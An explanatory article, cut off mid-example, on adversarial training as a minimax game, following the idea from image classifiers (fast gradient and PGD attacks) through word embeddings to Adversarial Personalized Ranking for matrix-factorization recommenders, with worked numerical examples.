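# Adversarial perturbation of model parameters as a minimax game, from classifiers to recommenders

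## Background: classifiers, recommenders and bounded perturbations

Adversarial perturbation of model parameters is a way of training machine-learning models. During training, an imagined adversary shifts the model's parameters, the numbers it learns, by a small, bounded amount in the direction that most increases its error. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to reduce that error. Researchers call this a minimax game because one player minimises the error that the other maximises. In the first version, between 2014 and 2017, the adversary altered the images that a classifier had to label. In 2018 researchers extended the method to recommender systems, which choose the films, products or posts to show somebody. There the adversary alters the numbers that the system has learned about its users and items. Researchers train recommenders this way to keep them stable when their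 parameters change slightly, to improve recommendations on new data, and to make them resist fake users.

### Classifiers, loss and gradient descent

A classifier takes an input x, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns a label y, such as "cat". The function that computes y from x has numerical parameters, written θ or Θ. A loss function turns each prediction into one number, low for a confident correct answer and high for a confident wrong one. Training adjusts the parameters to make the total loss over the training examples as small as possible.

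A simple example is a classifier with two inputs, two parameters and the score s = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂. The sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), maps any score to a number between 0 and 1, which can serve as the probability of the label +1. When +1 is the correct label, the logistic loss is −ln σ(s). With x = (1, 2) and θ = (0.5, −0.25), the score is 0, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693.

The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Here it is (−0.5, −1), so raising either parameter lowers the loss, and raising θ₂ lowers it twice as fast as raising θ₁. Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a learning rate η and subtracts the result from the parameters. With η = 0.1, the parameters become (0.55, −0.15), the score rises to 0.25 and the loss falls to 0.576. Stochastic gradient descent repeats this step many times,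 each time computing the gradient on one randomly drawn example or a small batch.

*Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), a set of lecture notes from MIT, describes the attack as the reverse of training. The attacker holds the parameters fixed and looks for a change to the input that makes the loss as large as possible. The loss depends on both x and θ, so it has a gradient with respect to each, and an adversary can follow either gradient to increase the loss.

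### Norms, balls and the budget ε

An adversary with no limit always wins, since enough noise ruins any prediction. The limit is a bound on the perturbation's norm, a single number that measures the size of a list of numbers. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squares. The L∞ norm (L-infinity) is the largest absolute value in the list. For the perturbation (3, −4), the L2 norm is 5 and the L∞ norm is 4.

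The ball of radius ε contains every perturbation whose norm is at most ε, the perturbation budget. For perturbations of two numbers, the L2 ball is a disc and the L∞ ball is a square. If ε = 0.5, the perturbation (0.3, 0.4) has L2 norm 0.5, so it lies on the edge of the disc. The L∞ limit allows (0.5, 0.5), which is a corner of the square, but its L2 norm is about 0.71, so it lies outside the disc.

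A value of ε means little without the norm. If a score has weights (3, 4), an adversary with an L2 budget of ε can change it by at most 5ε. With an L∞ budget of ε, the maximum is 7ε because, as Mądry and colleagues show, the best move shifts every entry by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the effects add up. The gap widens as the number of entries grows. With 64 entries, a corner of the L∞ ball is at an L2 distance of 8ε from the centre.

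### Recommendation from implicit feedback

Some recommenders learn from explicit ratings, such as four stars for a film, but most have only implicit feedback, such as clicks, purchases and views. *Item Recommendation from Implicit Feedback* (Rendle, 2021) defines the task as choosing the best few items for a user from a large catalogue, given only a record of past actions. That record contains no dislikes. Someone who has not bought a book may not want it, or may never have seen it.

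This gap in the data causes a problem for the obvious approach, which is to label every observed user-item pair 1 and every other pair 0, then fit a classifier. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012) point out in *BPR* that the items the system should recommend in future are all labelled 0. A model flexible enough to fit its training data exactly would therefore predict 0 for every item it still has to rank, and only the usual measures against overfitting prevent this.

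Matrix factorization (MF) is the standard model for the scores. It represents each user u by a learned vector p_u and each item i by a learned vector q_i of the same length. These vectors, called embeddings, make up the parameters Θ. The score is the inner product p_u·q_i, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. If p_u = (1, 2) and q_i = (0.5, 0.5), the score is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. Another item j with q_j = (1, −0.25) scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so item i ranks higher for this user.

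Real embeddings are longer. *Adversarial Personalized Ranking for Recommendation* (He, He and colleagues, 2018), the paper that extended the game to recommenders, uses embeddings of 64 numbers. One of its datasets holds 730,790 interactions between 25,677 users of the review site Yelp and 25,815 businesses. The model for that dataset has about 3.3 million parameters, or four and a half for every interaction, which gives it ample room to memorise the data.

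Matrix factorization is no longer at the forefront of recommender research. *HASTE* (2026) describes generative recommendation, in which a language model generates the next item's identifier as a short sequence of codes derived from the item's content. *IDs That Mean Something* (2026) reports that Google, Kuaishou and Meta have adopted such "semantic IDs" as input features in their ranking systems. But matrix factorization was still the strongest baseline for predicting ratings in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026), a replication study. It is also the model in which most of the ideas below are easiest to see.

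### The BPR loss, with numbers

Rendle and colleagues avoided the problem of the zeros by comparing items instead of labelling them. Their method, Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR), assumes only that a user prefers an item she chose to one she did not. Each training example is a triplet (u, i, j) of a user, a chosen item and another item, and its loss is

−ln σ(p_u·q_i − p_u·q_j).

A further term, the L2 regularizer, penalises large parameters to limit overfitting. Because every chosen item pairs with every unchosen item, there are far too many triplets to go through, so the training algorithm draws them at random.

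With the vectors above, the difference in scores is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, σ(1) is 0.731 and the loss is 0.313. If the user had chosen the other item, the difference would be −1 and the loss 1.313. If the two scores were equal, σ(0) would be 0.5 and the loss 0.693.

Every parameter's gradient contains the factor 1 − σ(difference), here 0.269. Anelli, Deldjoo and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effects of Adversarial Personalized Ranking Optimization Method on Recommendation Quality*, interpret this factor as a measure of how badly the model does on the triplet. It is near 1 when the unchosen item far outscores the chosen one, and near 0 when the chosen item is far ahead. One gradient step with η = 0.1, without the regularizer, moves the three vectors to roughly (0.987, 2.020), (0.527, 0.554) and (0.973, −0.304). The score difference grows to 1.29 and the loss drops to 0.243.

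These steps soon become tiny. After a few passes through the data, Anelli and colleagues found the factor below 0.01 for more than 85% of triplets on a set of Amazon ratings and for 65% on a small set of film ratings. By then ordinary BPR training has little left to correct on most examples, whether or not the model ranks new items well.

BPR also serves as a baseline here, and it is easy to get wrong. In *Revisiting BPR*, Milogradskii, Lashinin and colleagues (2024) compared open-source versions with the original and found that some lost up to half of its performance. With careful tuning, BPR came close to the best current methods, and on a large music dataset it beat Mult-VAE, a well-known neural recommender, by 10%. Any new method's lead over BPR therefore depends partly on how well the BPR baseline was implemented and tuned.

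### Held-out testing, HR and NDCG

A model with a low training loss may have only memorized its training data, so experimenters test it on interactions it has not seen. In the leave-one-out protocol, they remove one interaction per user, usually the latest, train on the rest, and check how high the model ranks the removed item for that user.

The hit ratio, HR@K, is the share of users whose held-out item appears among the top K. Normalized discounted cumulative gain, NDCG@K, also accounts for the item's position. *Informed Dataset Selection* (2025) explains its general form, which compares the actual ranking with the best possible one on a scale from 0 to 1. With a single held-out item per user, it reduces to the rule in *From Implicit to Explicit feedback* (2021), under which an item at position r scores log 2 / log(r + 1) if r is at most K, and 0 otherwise. First place scores 1, second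 0.63, third 0.5 and tenth 0.29. For two users whose held-out items rank third and fortieth, HR@10 is 0.5 and NDCG@10 is 0.25. Moving the third-placed item up to first would leave HR@10 unchanged and double NDCG@10.

Scores from different papers are seldom comparable. *From Implicit to Explicit feedback* ranks the held-out item within a list of 1,000 and evaluates the top 10, whereas He and colleagues rank every item the user did not interact with in training, over 25,000 in the Yelp data, and evaluate the top 100 by default. Leave-one-out also lets the model learn from events later than the one it has to predict, because it removes each user's last action but keeps what other users did afterwards. Milogradskii and colleagues describe splitting the data at a single date for all users as the current standard, but most of the older results on adversarial training predate it.

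### BPR as a classifier over triplets

The BPR loss has the same form as the logistic loss of the two-parameter classifier, but with the difference between two scores in place of the single score. Rendle and colleagues described their method in these terms, as an attempt to classify the difference between two predictions. The predicted probability that user u ranks item i above item j is σ(p_u·q_i − p_u·q_j), which is 0.73 in the worked example. Swapping the two items gives 1 − 0.73 = 0.27, so the reversed triplet adds no information and training can omit it.

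| | Image classifier | BPR with matrix factorization |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Pixel values | IDs of a user, a chosen item and another item |
| Parameters | Network weights | User and item embeddings |
| Score | Output for "cat" | p_u·q_i − p_u·q_j |
| Label | Cat or not | Chosen item ranks higher, or not |
| Loss | −ln σ(score) | −ln σ(score) |

He et al. based their argument on this correspondence. Small, carefully chosen changes were known to fool image classifiers, so if BPR is also a classifier, it may share the weakness. That is a good reason to run the experiment, but it is not yet evidence, because the top row of the table does not match. An adversary can change pixel values by small amounts, which is impossible with IDs.

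### What an adversary can change

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, sorts attacks by what the attacker controls. It lists six capabilities, three of which matter here: control of the inputs to a finished model, the training data, and the model's parameters.

An evasion attack changes a model's input at the time of use, and the classic example is an altered photograph. This hardly makes sense for a recommender that identifies users and items only by ID, because adding 1 to user 17 gives user 18, a different person with different tastes. *A survey on Adversarial Recommender Systems* (Deldjoo, Di Noia and Merra, 2020) makes this point about the expression "ID + δ". *Robust Recommender System* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2023) adds the practical obstacle that many recommenders cannot handle a new user until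 somebody updates the model, which is why the survey covers only changes made during training. If a system also takes in product photographs or text, an adversary can make small changes to those inputs.

Poisoning attacks, which change the training data, are the familiar threat to recommenders. The attacker registers fake users and has them click, buy or rate to push an item up or down the rankings. Deldjoo and colleagues trace hand-made fake profiles back to the early 2000s and date the first ones optimised by machine learning to 2016. The attacker's budget is the number of fake accounts and the number of ratings each one gives. In the Yelp data, a budget of one per cent of users would be 257 fake accounts.

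Real attackers can sometimes change the learned parameters too. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of federated learning, where many parties send updates to a shared model and one of them may send a malicious update. The game over a recommender's embeddings does not require such an attacker, because the people training the model compute the worst perturbation Δ within the budget themselves, use it for one training step and then discard it. Whether this also helps against fake users is a separate question, because fake users affect the embeddings only through training, and a count of 257 accounts does not convert directly into a norm on Δ.

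## 2014 to 2017: the minimax game over a classifier's inputs

### The discovery of adversarial examples

At the end of 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a good image classifier can give different labels to two photographs that look identical. Researchers had generally assumed that it would not. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the perturbation r with the smallest L2 norm that made a network label x + r as l. The exact minimum is too hard to compute for a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for the label l.

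The search succeeded for every network and every image they tried, and the altered images, which they called adversarial examples, were hard to tell from the originals. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, adversarial alterations averaging 0.065 per pixel reduced one network's accuracy to zero. Random noise of 0.3 per pixel, almost five times as large, made the same network misclassify only 4.3% of images. A fifth of the adversarial examples built for that network also fooled a smaller one, so the weakness was not specific to a single training run.

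Szegedy and colleagues also trained a small digit network on adversarial examples, and its test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% under ordinary regularization. They saw this improvement only when they perturbed the outputs of the network's layers as well as the images, and perturbing the higher layers seemed to help most. But each attack required a slow search, which made larger experiments impractical.

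### The fast gradient step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with one gradient computation. Near an image x, the loss is approximately a linear function of the perturbation δ:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The adversary cannot change L(x), so the task is to make g·δ as large as the budget allows.

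Under an L∞ budget, the best move is the same as for any linear score, a shift of the full ε in every entry, here with the sign of the matching entry of g:

δ = ε · sign(g).

Under an L2 budget, g·δ equals the length of g times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them. It is largest when δ points along g and uses the whole budget:

δ = ε · g/‖g‖₂.

Take a logistic classifier with weights θ = (3, −4) and an input x = (0.7, 0.05) whose correct label is +1. The score is 2.1 − 0.2 = 1.9. The gradient of the loss with respect to x is −(1 − σ(1.9))·θ, or about (−0.39, 0.52). With ε = 0.3, the two steps give:

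| Budget | Perturbation | New input | Score | Probability of +1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | (0.70, 0.05) | 1.9 | 0.87 | 0.139 |
| L2 | (−0.18, 0.24) | (0.52, 0.29) | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.513 |
| L∞ | (−0.30, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.35) | −0.2 | 0.45 | 0.798 |

Only the L∞ step changes the predicted label. Both steps are the worst possible within their budgets, because this classifier's score is linear in x and the loss always rises as the score falls. For a deep network, a step computed this way only approximates the worst one.

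A perturbation of 0.3 is large when there are only two inputs, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the effect on the score grows with the number of inputs. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If every weight is 0.1 or −0.1 and ε is 0.25, the fast gradient step changes the score by 784 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 19.6. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically change it by about 0.7, 28 times less.

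*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argued that neural networks are vulnerable because designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. Its fast gradient sign step caused an 89.4% error rate in a deep MNIST network at ε = 0.25. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are more non-linear along the fast gradient direction than along random ones, the opposite of what the argument assumes.

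A newer explanation is based on superposition, in which networks represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap in direction. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of ResNet-18, an image network that computes scores for 1,000 classes from 512 numbers. Natural images activate few features at once, which keeps interference between features small, but an adversary can activate combinations that natural images never produce. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) makes a similar case.

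Because the step took little computation, Goodfellow and colleagues could use it throughout training. They minimised the average of the loss on each original image and the loss on its perturbed copy, recomputing the perturbation as the network changed. For a large MNIST network, the test error fell from 1.14% to 0.78% on ordinary images and from 89.4% to 17.9% on fast gradient examples. When they trained with random noise of the same size instead, the error on fast gradient examples was still at least 86%.

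### The minimax objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the whole procedure as one optimisation problem:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The expression in brackets is the inner maximisation. For one image x with label y, the adversary chooses the perturbation that makes the loss largest. E averages this worst-case loss over all images, each with its own perturbation. The outer minimisation finds the weights that make this average as small as possible. Earlier attacks and defences become special cases. For example, the fast gradient step is a quick, rough solution to the inner maximisation.

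A rough solution can be misleading. The table below gives the accuracy of one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, after Mądry and colleagues trained it in three ways. Perturbations are limited to an L∞ norm of 8, on a pixel scale from 0 to 255.

| Training | Original images | Fast gradient attack | 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
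| On fast gradient examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On 7-step examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network in the middle row did better on attacked images than on untouched ones. The one-step adversary produces such a narrow range of perturbations that the network overfitted to them. It had no resistance to a stronger attack.

The stronger attack is projected gradient ascent. Mądry and colleagues use the equivalent name projected gradient descent (PGD), meaning descent on the negative of the loss. It starts from a random point in the ball and repeats

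δ ← Π( δ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δ, y)) ).

Here α is a step size smaller than ε, and each step uses the gradient at the current point. If a step takes δ outside the ball, the projection Π brings it back. For an L∞ ball, Π clips every entry to the range from −ε to ε. For an L2 ball, it shrinks the vector to length ε, so with ε = 1 the perturbation (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). For training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2, which could move a pixel by 14 if there were no projection.

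The loss has many local peaks within the ball, so the ascent may miss the highest one. When the ascent was restarted from 100,000 random points for each of several images, the runs ended far apart but at nearly the same loss. This is good evidence that attackers who rely on gradients will not do much better, although it cannot exclude a rare, much higher peak. The ascent also slows training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computing time as an ordinary one.

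### Danskin's theorem and the outer step

To update the weights, the learner needs the gradient of the worst-case loss φ(θ) = max L(θ, x + δ, y). This looks awkward, because a change in θ also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, from 1966, removes the difficulty. If the loss is smooth in θ and a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y).

The learner can find δ*, hold it fixed and take an ordinary gradient step on the perturbed image. This works because δ* is already the adversary's best choice, so adjusting it slightly in response to a tiny change in θ gains the adversary almost nothing.

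This holds for the small classifier. Its worst score under the L∞ budget is θ·x − ε‖θ‖₁, where ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, here 7. The worst-case loss is therefore ln(1 + exp(ε‖θ‖₁ − θ·x)), and its gradient with respect to θ is about (−0.22, −0.19). The ordinary loss has the same gradient at the perturbed input (0.40, 0.35). A step with learning rate 1 moves the weights to (3.22, −3.81) and lowers the worst-case loss from 0.798 to 0.716. A step computed on the original input would leave the second weight almost unchanged, at −3.99, and lower the worst-case loss only to 0.777.

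Deep networks break all the conditions. Common components such as the rectified linear unit, which replaces negative values with zero, put kinks in the loss. Gradient ascent finds a local peak, which may not be the maximum. Several perturbations may also be equally bad. Mądry and colleagues answered that training will almost never land exactly on a kink, and that a step computed at a local peak still reduces the loss for that attack.

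They also stated, as a corollary, that the gradient at any maximiser gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss, even when there are several maximisers. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) proved this false in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. One of them, Cevher, gives a short counterexample in a lecture from *Challenges in Robust Machine Learning*. Let the loss be θδ, with δ between −1 and 1, so the worst case is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ gives the same loss. If the adversary chooses δ = 1, the gradient is 1 and the learner moves θ below zero, where the worst-case loss is higher.

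The corollary holds in a modified form for losses that are convex in the parameters. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) explains that the gradient at any maximiser is then a valid subgradient, a substitute for the gradient that convex optimisation methods can use. Neural networks do not meet that condition. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also describes a case where an inaccurate solution to the inner maximisation yields a gradient of zero, so training stops.

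PGD training works better in practice than the theory can justify. Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training. Latorre and colleagues designed a corrected update that made faster progress early on, but standard PGD training still gave better results for networks with the usual components, and they could not explain why.

### What ε means for an image

In this game, ε represents how far an image's pixels can change before the correct label might change too. Goodfellow and colleagues first based it on the precision of the data. A digital image often stores 256 levels per pixel, and no classifier should depend on differences smaller than one level. For MNIST they justified the much larger value of 0.25 by noting that each pixel is essentially ink or no ink, and that people can still read the altered digits. Mądry and colleagues observe that with ε above 0.5 on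 a scale from 0 to 1, the adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which no classifier could label.

The norm is only a rough substitute for what people see. Bartoldson and colleagues asked people to label CIFAR-10 images attacked at the usual budget of 8/255 and estimated that about 10% no longer fitted their original labels. This widely used ε is therefore slightly too large for its purpose, and a classifier could score perfectly against it only by giving some images labels that people reject.

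### The cost in accuracy, and the position in 2026

From the start, training networks to resist attack made them less accurate on unaltered images. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, PGD training reduced this accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%, and in a narrower network from 92.7% to 79.4%. On MNIST it fell only from 99.2% to 98.8%, but very small networks trained against the strong adversary assigned every image to one class. Mądry and colleagues concluded that separating whole balls of images takes a more complicated boundary, and therefore a larger network, than separating single points.

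Adversarial training still lowers accuracy on clean inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The average gap in clean accuracy ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset and perturbation budget. It was smallest for CIFAR-10 under a weak L2 budget and largest for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

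Adversarial training remains the standard defence, and its results have improved considerably since 2017. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison correctly classifies 93.6% of clean images and 75.3% of images attacked with ε = 8/255. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the figures are 78.8% and 62.1%, with attacks at ε = 4/255. Much of the progress on CIFAR-10 came from larger networks and synthetic training images. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million synthetic images for one model. They predicted from their experiments that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, however much computing power was used.

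Recent work mostly refines this method. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) improved robustness by using diffusion models' internal representations as well as the synthetic images they generate. The approach in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) takes less computation because it skips full adversarial training, but it is less accurate on both clean and attacked images. *GRAPE* (2026) lists the remaining problems as unstable training, heavy computation and robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but stalls or falls on new ones.

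Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that the two players should not share a single loss. Cevher illustrates the problem with a picture of a dog and four possible labels. One perturbation gives "dog" a probability of 0.49 and "cat" 0.51, which is an error with a loss of 0.71. Another gives "dog" 0.26 and every other label slightly less, which is a correct answer with a loss of 1.35. An adversary who maximises the loss picks the second and misses the error. This cannot happen with only two outcomes, because a wrong answer always has a higher loss than a correct one. The BPR loss compares two items, so it does not have this fault.

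Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, still describe robustness to small bounded perturbations as largely unsolved. They call it a "toy" problem compared with attacks on language models, where nobody has found an equally clear bound on the attacker.

### Perturbing word embeddings

A word can't be altered slightly, a problem that user and item IDs would later pose for recommenders. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) therefore perturbed the words' embeddings. Their network replaces each word of a review with its learned vector and predicts a label from the sequence. They joined a review's vectors into one long vector s, computed the gradient g of the loss with respect to s, and added the L2 step ε · g/‖g‖₂ to s. Training minimised the sum of the ordinary loss and the loss on the perturbed sequence.

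Unlike pixels, embeddings have no fixed scale, so training can weaken a perturbation's effect by making the embeddings larger. Suppose the input (0.7, 0.05) in the earlier example is an embedding. If training multiplies it by 10 and divides the weights (3, −4) by 10, the score is still 1.9 and every prediction stays the same. But an L2 perturbation of 0.3 can now change the score by at most 0.15, down from 1.5, even though the model has not become any more stable. Goodfellow and colleagues had already seen this when they perturbed hidden layers and the network made its internal values very large.

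Miyato and colleagues normalised the embeddings so that the model could not make the perturbation insignificant by enlarging them. They subtracted the vocabulary's mean embedding from each vector and divided by the standard deviation, weighting both statistics by word frequency. This fixed the embeddings' overall scale, so a given ε stayed the same size relative to them. In the model for IMDB film reviews, a typical normalised embedding of 256 numbers had a length of about 16. An ε of 5, which worked well, limited the total perturbation across a review. Spread evenly over an average review of 239 words, a perturbation of that size would move each embedding by about 0.3, or 2% of its length.

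They presented this as a way to improve predictions on new reviews, not as a defence. The perturbed vectors correspond to no actual words, and an attacker who writes text cannot reach the embeddings. They therefore chose ε by validation accuracy rather than by what a person could notice. The error rate on IMDB fell from 7.39% to 6.21%. Random perturbations reduced it only to 7.20%, which indicates that most of the gain came from the choice of direction rather than from noise. A variant that also learned from unlabelled reviews, by keeping the predictions stable under perturbation, reached 5.91%. This milder game made a text classifier more accurate on clean data, whereas PGD training made image classifiers less accurate.

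Although word embeddings are parameters, the adversary perturbs only the copies of the vectors that the network has looked up for one review. If "good" occurs in two reviews, it receives a different perturbation in each, and its stored vector changes only when the learner updates it. The adversary is therefore still perturbing inputs, one example at a time, whereas in the 2018 version of the game for recommenders it perturbs the stored user and item vectors.

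## 2018: the adversary moves to a recommender's parameters

### Why the perturbation goes on the embeddings

To test whether BPR is as fragile as image classifiers, He and colleagues needed a change to a recommender comparable to slightly altering a photograph. Changing the IDs in a triplet doesn't work, because replacing one user with another may also change which item should rank higher.

They therefore perturbed the embeddings instead, which are continuous and can change by any amount. They assumed that a robust model should behave very differently only after large changes to its parameters. Adversarial perturbations did far more damage than random ones of the same size, a sign that the model was fragile. From this, the researchers concluded that the BPR-trained model had learned a complicated function that overfits its training data.

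This premise is weaker than the one for images. A person can look at a slightly noisy photograph and confirm that its label still holds. The recommender method assumes that a user still prefers item i to item j after the user's vector shifts, but no one can confirm this by inspecting the new vector, which might accurately describe some other user. He and colleagues also distinguished their aim from the older meaning of robustness in recommender research, resistance to fake user profiles, and called that work "orthogonal" to their own.

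### What corresponds to what

The game over triplets is closer to the text version than to the image version. The table sets the three side by side.

| | Images (Mądry and colleagues) | Text (Miyato and colleagues) | Recommender (He and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | An image | A review | A triplet (u, i, j) |
| Label | The class of the object | The sentiment or topic | The chosen item ranks higher |
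| What the adversary changes | Pixels | Copies of the word vectors | User and item embeddings |
| What one budget ε covers | One image | All the vectors in one review | One embedding |
| Norm | Mainly L∞ | L2 | L2 |
| What the learner minimises | Perturbed loss | Ordinary loss plus perturbed loss | Ordinary loss plus λ times perturbed loss |

For a single triplet, changing the stored embeddings has the same effect on the loss as changing copies of them, because the model looks up three vectors and computes two inner products either way. The two differ when several triplets share a vector. Shifting the stored embedding of a popular film changes every user's score for that film, whereas perturbing a pixel affects one photograph. Deldjoo and colleagues point out that this dependence between users can make a recommender more robust, because each prediction rests on many people's behaviour, but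 can also spread the effect of an attack on one user to others.

Other researchers soon perturbed user and item embeddings too. In 2020, Deldjoo and colleagues tabulated 17 methods for attacking or defending recommendation accuracy, 11 of which do this. Most of the others act on side information such as product images, or on user profiles.

### The objective

He and colleagues named their method Adversarial Personalized Ranking (APR). Its minimax objective is

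min over Θ, max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of L_BPR(Θ) + λ L_BPR(Θ + Δ).

Here Θ contains all the embeddings, and L_BPR is the BPR loss over the training triplets. The first term is the ordinary loss, which the adversary cannot affect. The second is the same loss after the adversary has added Δ to the embeddings, multiplied by the adversarial weight λ. If λ is 0, APR reduces to BPR. If ε is 0, the two losses are equal, and the learner minimises the BPR loss multiplied by 1 + λ. He and colleagues treat the second term as a regularizer because it penalises a model whose rankings change easily. Their working formula applies the L2 regularizer only once, to the unperturbed embeddings.

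Mądry and colleagues' objective for images has no counterpart to the first term because their learner trains only on perturbed examples. Deldjoo and colleagues say λ controls the trade-off between accuracy on clean data and robustness, and they limit it to values between 0 and 1. He and colleagues, however, tried values from 0.001 to 1,000 and settled on 1.

ε limits the perturbation of each embedding separately, as He and colleagues explain in a footnote, although the formula appears to limit the whole of Δ. They call this a "max-norm constraint", meaning a maximum on the L2 norm of each vector, not a limit on the L∞ norm. If the adversary shifts every one of the Yelp model's 51,492 vectors by 0.5, the default ε, the whole perturbation has an L2 norm of about 113. If 0.5 were the limit for the whole perturbation, an even spread would move each vector by only 0.002. A value of ε from APR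 is therefore not comparable with one from a method that bounds all the weights of a network together.

A shift of 0.5 spread evenly across an embedding of 64 numbers changes each number by 0.0625. The limit on the shift is the same for every user and item, however long its embedding vector is. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (2024) later replaced this limit with a separate magnitude for each user. Miyato and colleagues normalised their word embeddings, but APR does not normalise its embeddings, so a model can weaken the adversary by making its vectors longer, and only the L2 regularizer counteracts this.

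### The training algorithm

APR applied to matrix factorization is called Adversarial Matrix Factorization (AMF). For one triplet, m is the score margin p_u·q_i − p_u·q_j. Training proceeds as follows.

1. Train the embeddings with ordinary BPR until they have mostly converged, which took 1,000 passes through the data in He and colleagues' experiments.
2. Draw a triplet (u, i, j) at random.
3. Compute the gradient Γ of the perturbed loss with respect to the perturbation, starting from Δ = 0. It has one part for each of the three vectors:

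   Γ_u = −λ(1 − σ(m))(q_i − q_j)

   Γ_i = −λ(1 − σ(m)) p_u

   Γ_j = λ(1 − σ(m)) p_u

4. Scale each part to length ε, so that Δ_u = ε Γ_u/‖Γ_u‖, and likewise for Δ_i and Δ_j. This is the fast gradient step under an L2 budget.
5. Hold Δ fixed and take one gradient step on Θ, with learning rate η, to reduce

   −ln σ(m(Θ)) − λ ln σ(m(Θ + Δ)) + λ_Θ‖Θ‖²,

   where λ_Θ is the strength of the L2 regularizer.
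6. Discard Δ and return to step 2.

In step 4, the adversary pushes the user's vector away from the chosen item's and towards the other item's. It also pushes the chosen item's vector away from the user's and pulls the other item's vector closer. The factor λ(1 − σ(m)) appears in all three parts of the gradient, so it cancels when the algorithm rescales them. The perturbation therefore has its full length even on a triplet that the model already ranks very confidently.

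Step 5 treats Δ as a constant, although the adversary computed it from Θ. Miyato and colleagues did the same for text, computing the perturbation from a frozen copy of the parameters so that no gradients passed back through that computation. The procedure needs two gradient computations per step, where BPR needs one. It works for any recommender whose score is differentiable, because a deep-learning library can compute Γ automatically.

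He and colleagues argue that perturbations become useful only when the model starts to overfit, and that ordinary training is enough while it still underfits, so step 1 pre-trains the model without them. Another reason to pre-train is that embeddings usually start as short random vectors, which a fixed shift of 0.5 would swamp. He and colleagues suggested varying ε during training as an alternative, but left that for later work.

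In practice, training used mini-batches of 512 triplets. A user or item may occur in several triplets of the same batch, but it receives only one perturbation. To compute it, the algorithm adds up the gradients from all the triplets that contain that user or item, then scales the sum to length ε. An item can be the chosen item in one triplet and the unchosen one in another, so its gradients may partly cancel.

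Suppose a user with vector (0.6, 0.8) chose item i, a user with vector (0.8, 0.6) chose another item over it, and both margins are 1. The first triplet pushes q_i in the direction (−0.6, −0.8), and the second pushes it in the direction (0.8, 0.6). The sum points along (0.2, −0.2), which gives a perturbation of about (0.71ε, −0.71ε). This lowers the first user's score for the item by about 0.14ε and raises the second user's by the same amount. If the adversary could perturb q_i separately for each triplet, each score would change by ε.

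The formula for APR and the algorithm therefore describe slightly different adversaries. The formula uses one Δ for all the triplets in the data. The single-triplet algorithm computes a new Δ for each triplet, and the sum of these separate worst-case losses is always at least as large as the worst-case loss under one shared Δ. Mini-batches fall in between. On the Yelp data, a batch of 512 triplets contains at most 1,536 of the 51,492 vectors, and many of them occur only once, so the adversary in practice is closer to the single-triplet one. Elliot, an open-source library for recommender experiments, includes AMF with this one-step adversary and with a later multi-step one.

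### One triplet, worked through

Take a user with p_u = (0.6, 0.8), who chose an item with q_i = (0.8, 1.0) and did not choose another with q_j = (0.2, 0.2). The scores are 1.28 and 0.28, so the margin is 1. The difference q_i − q_j is (0.6, 0.8), the same as the user's vector, and its length is 1. That makes the fast gradient step easy to follow, since every perturbation lies along one line:

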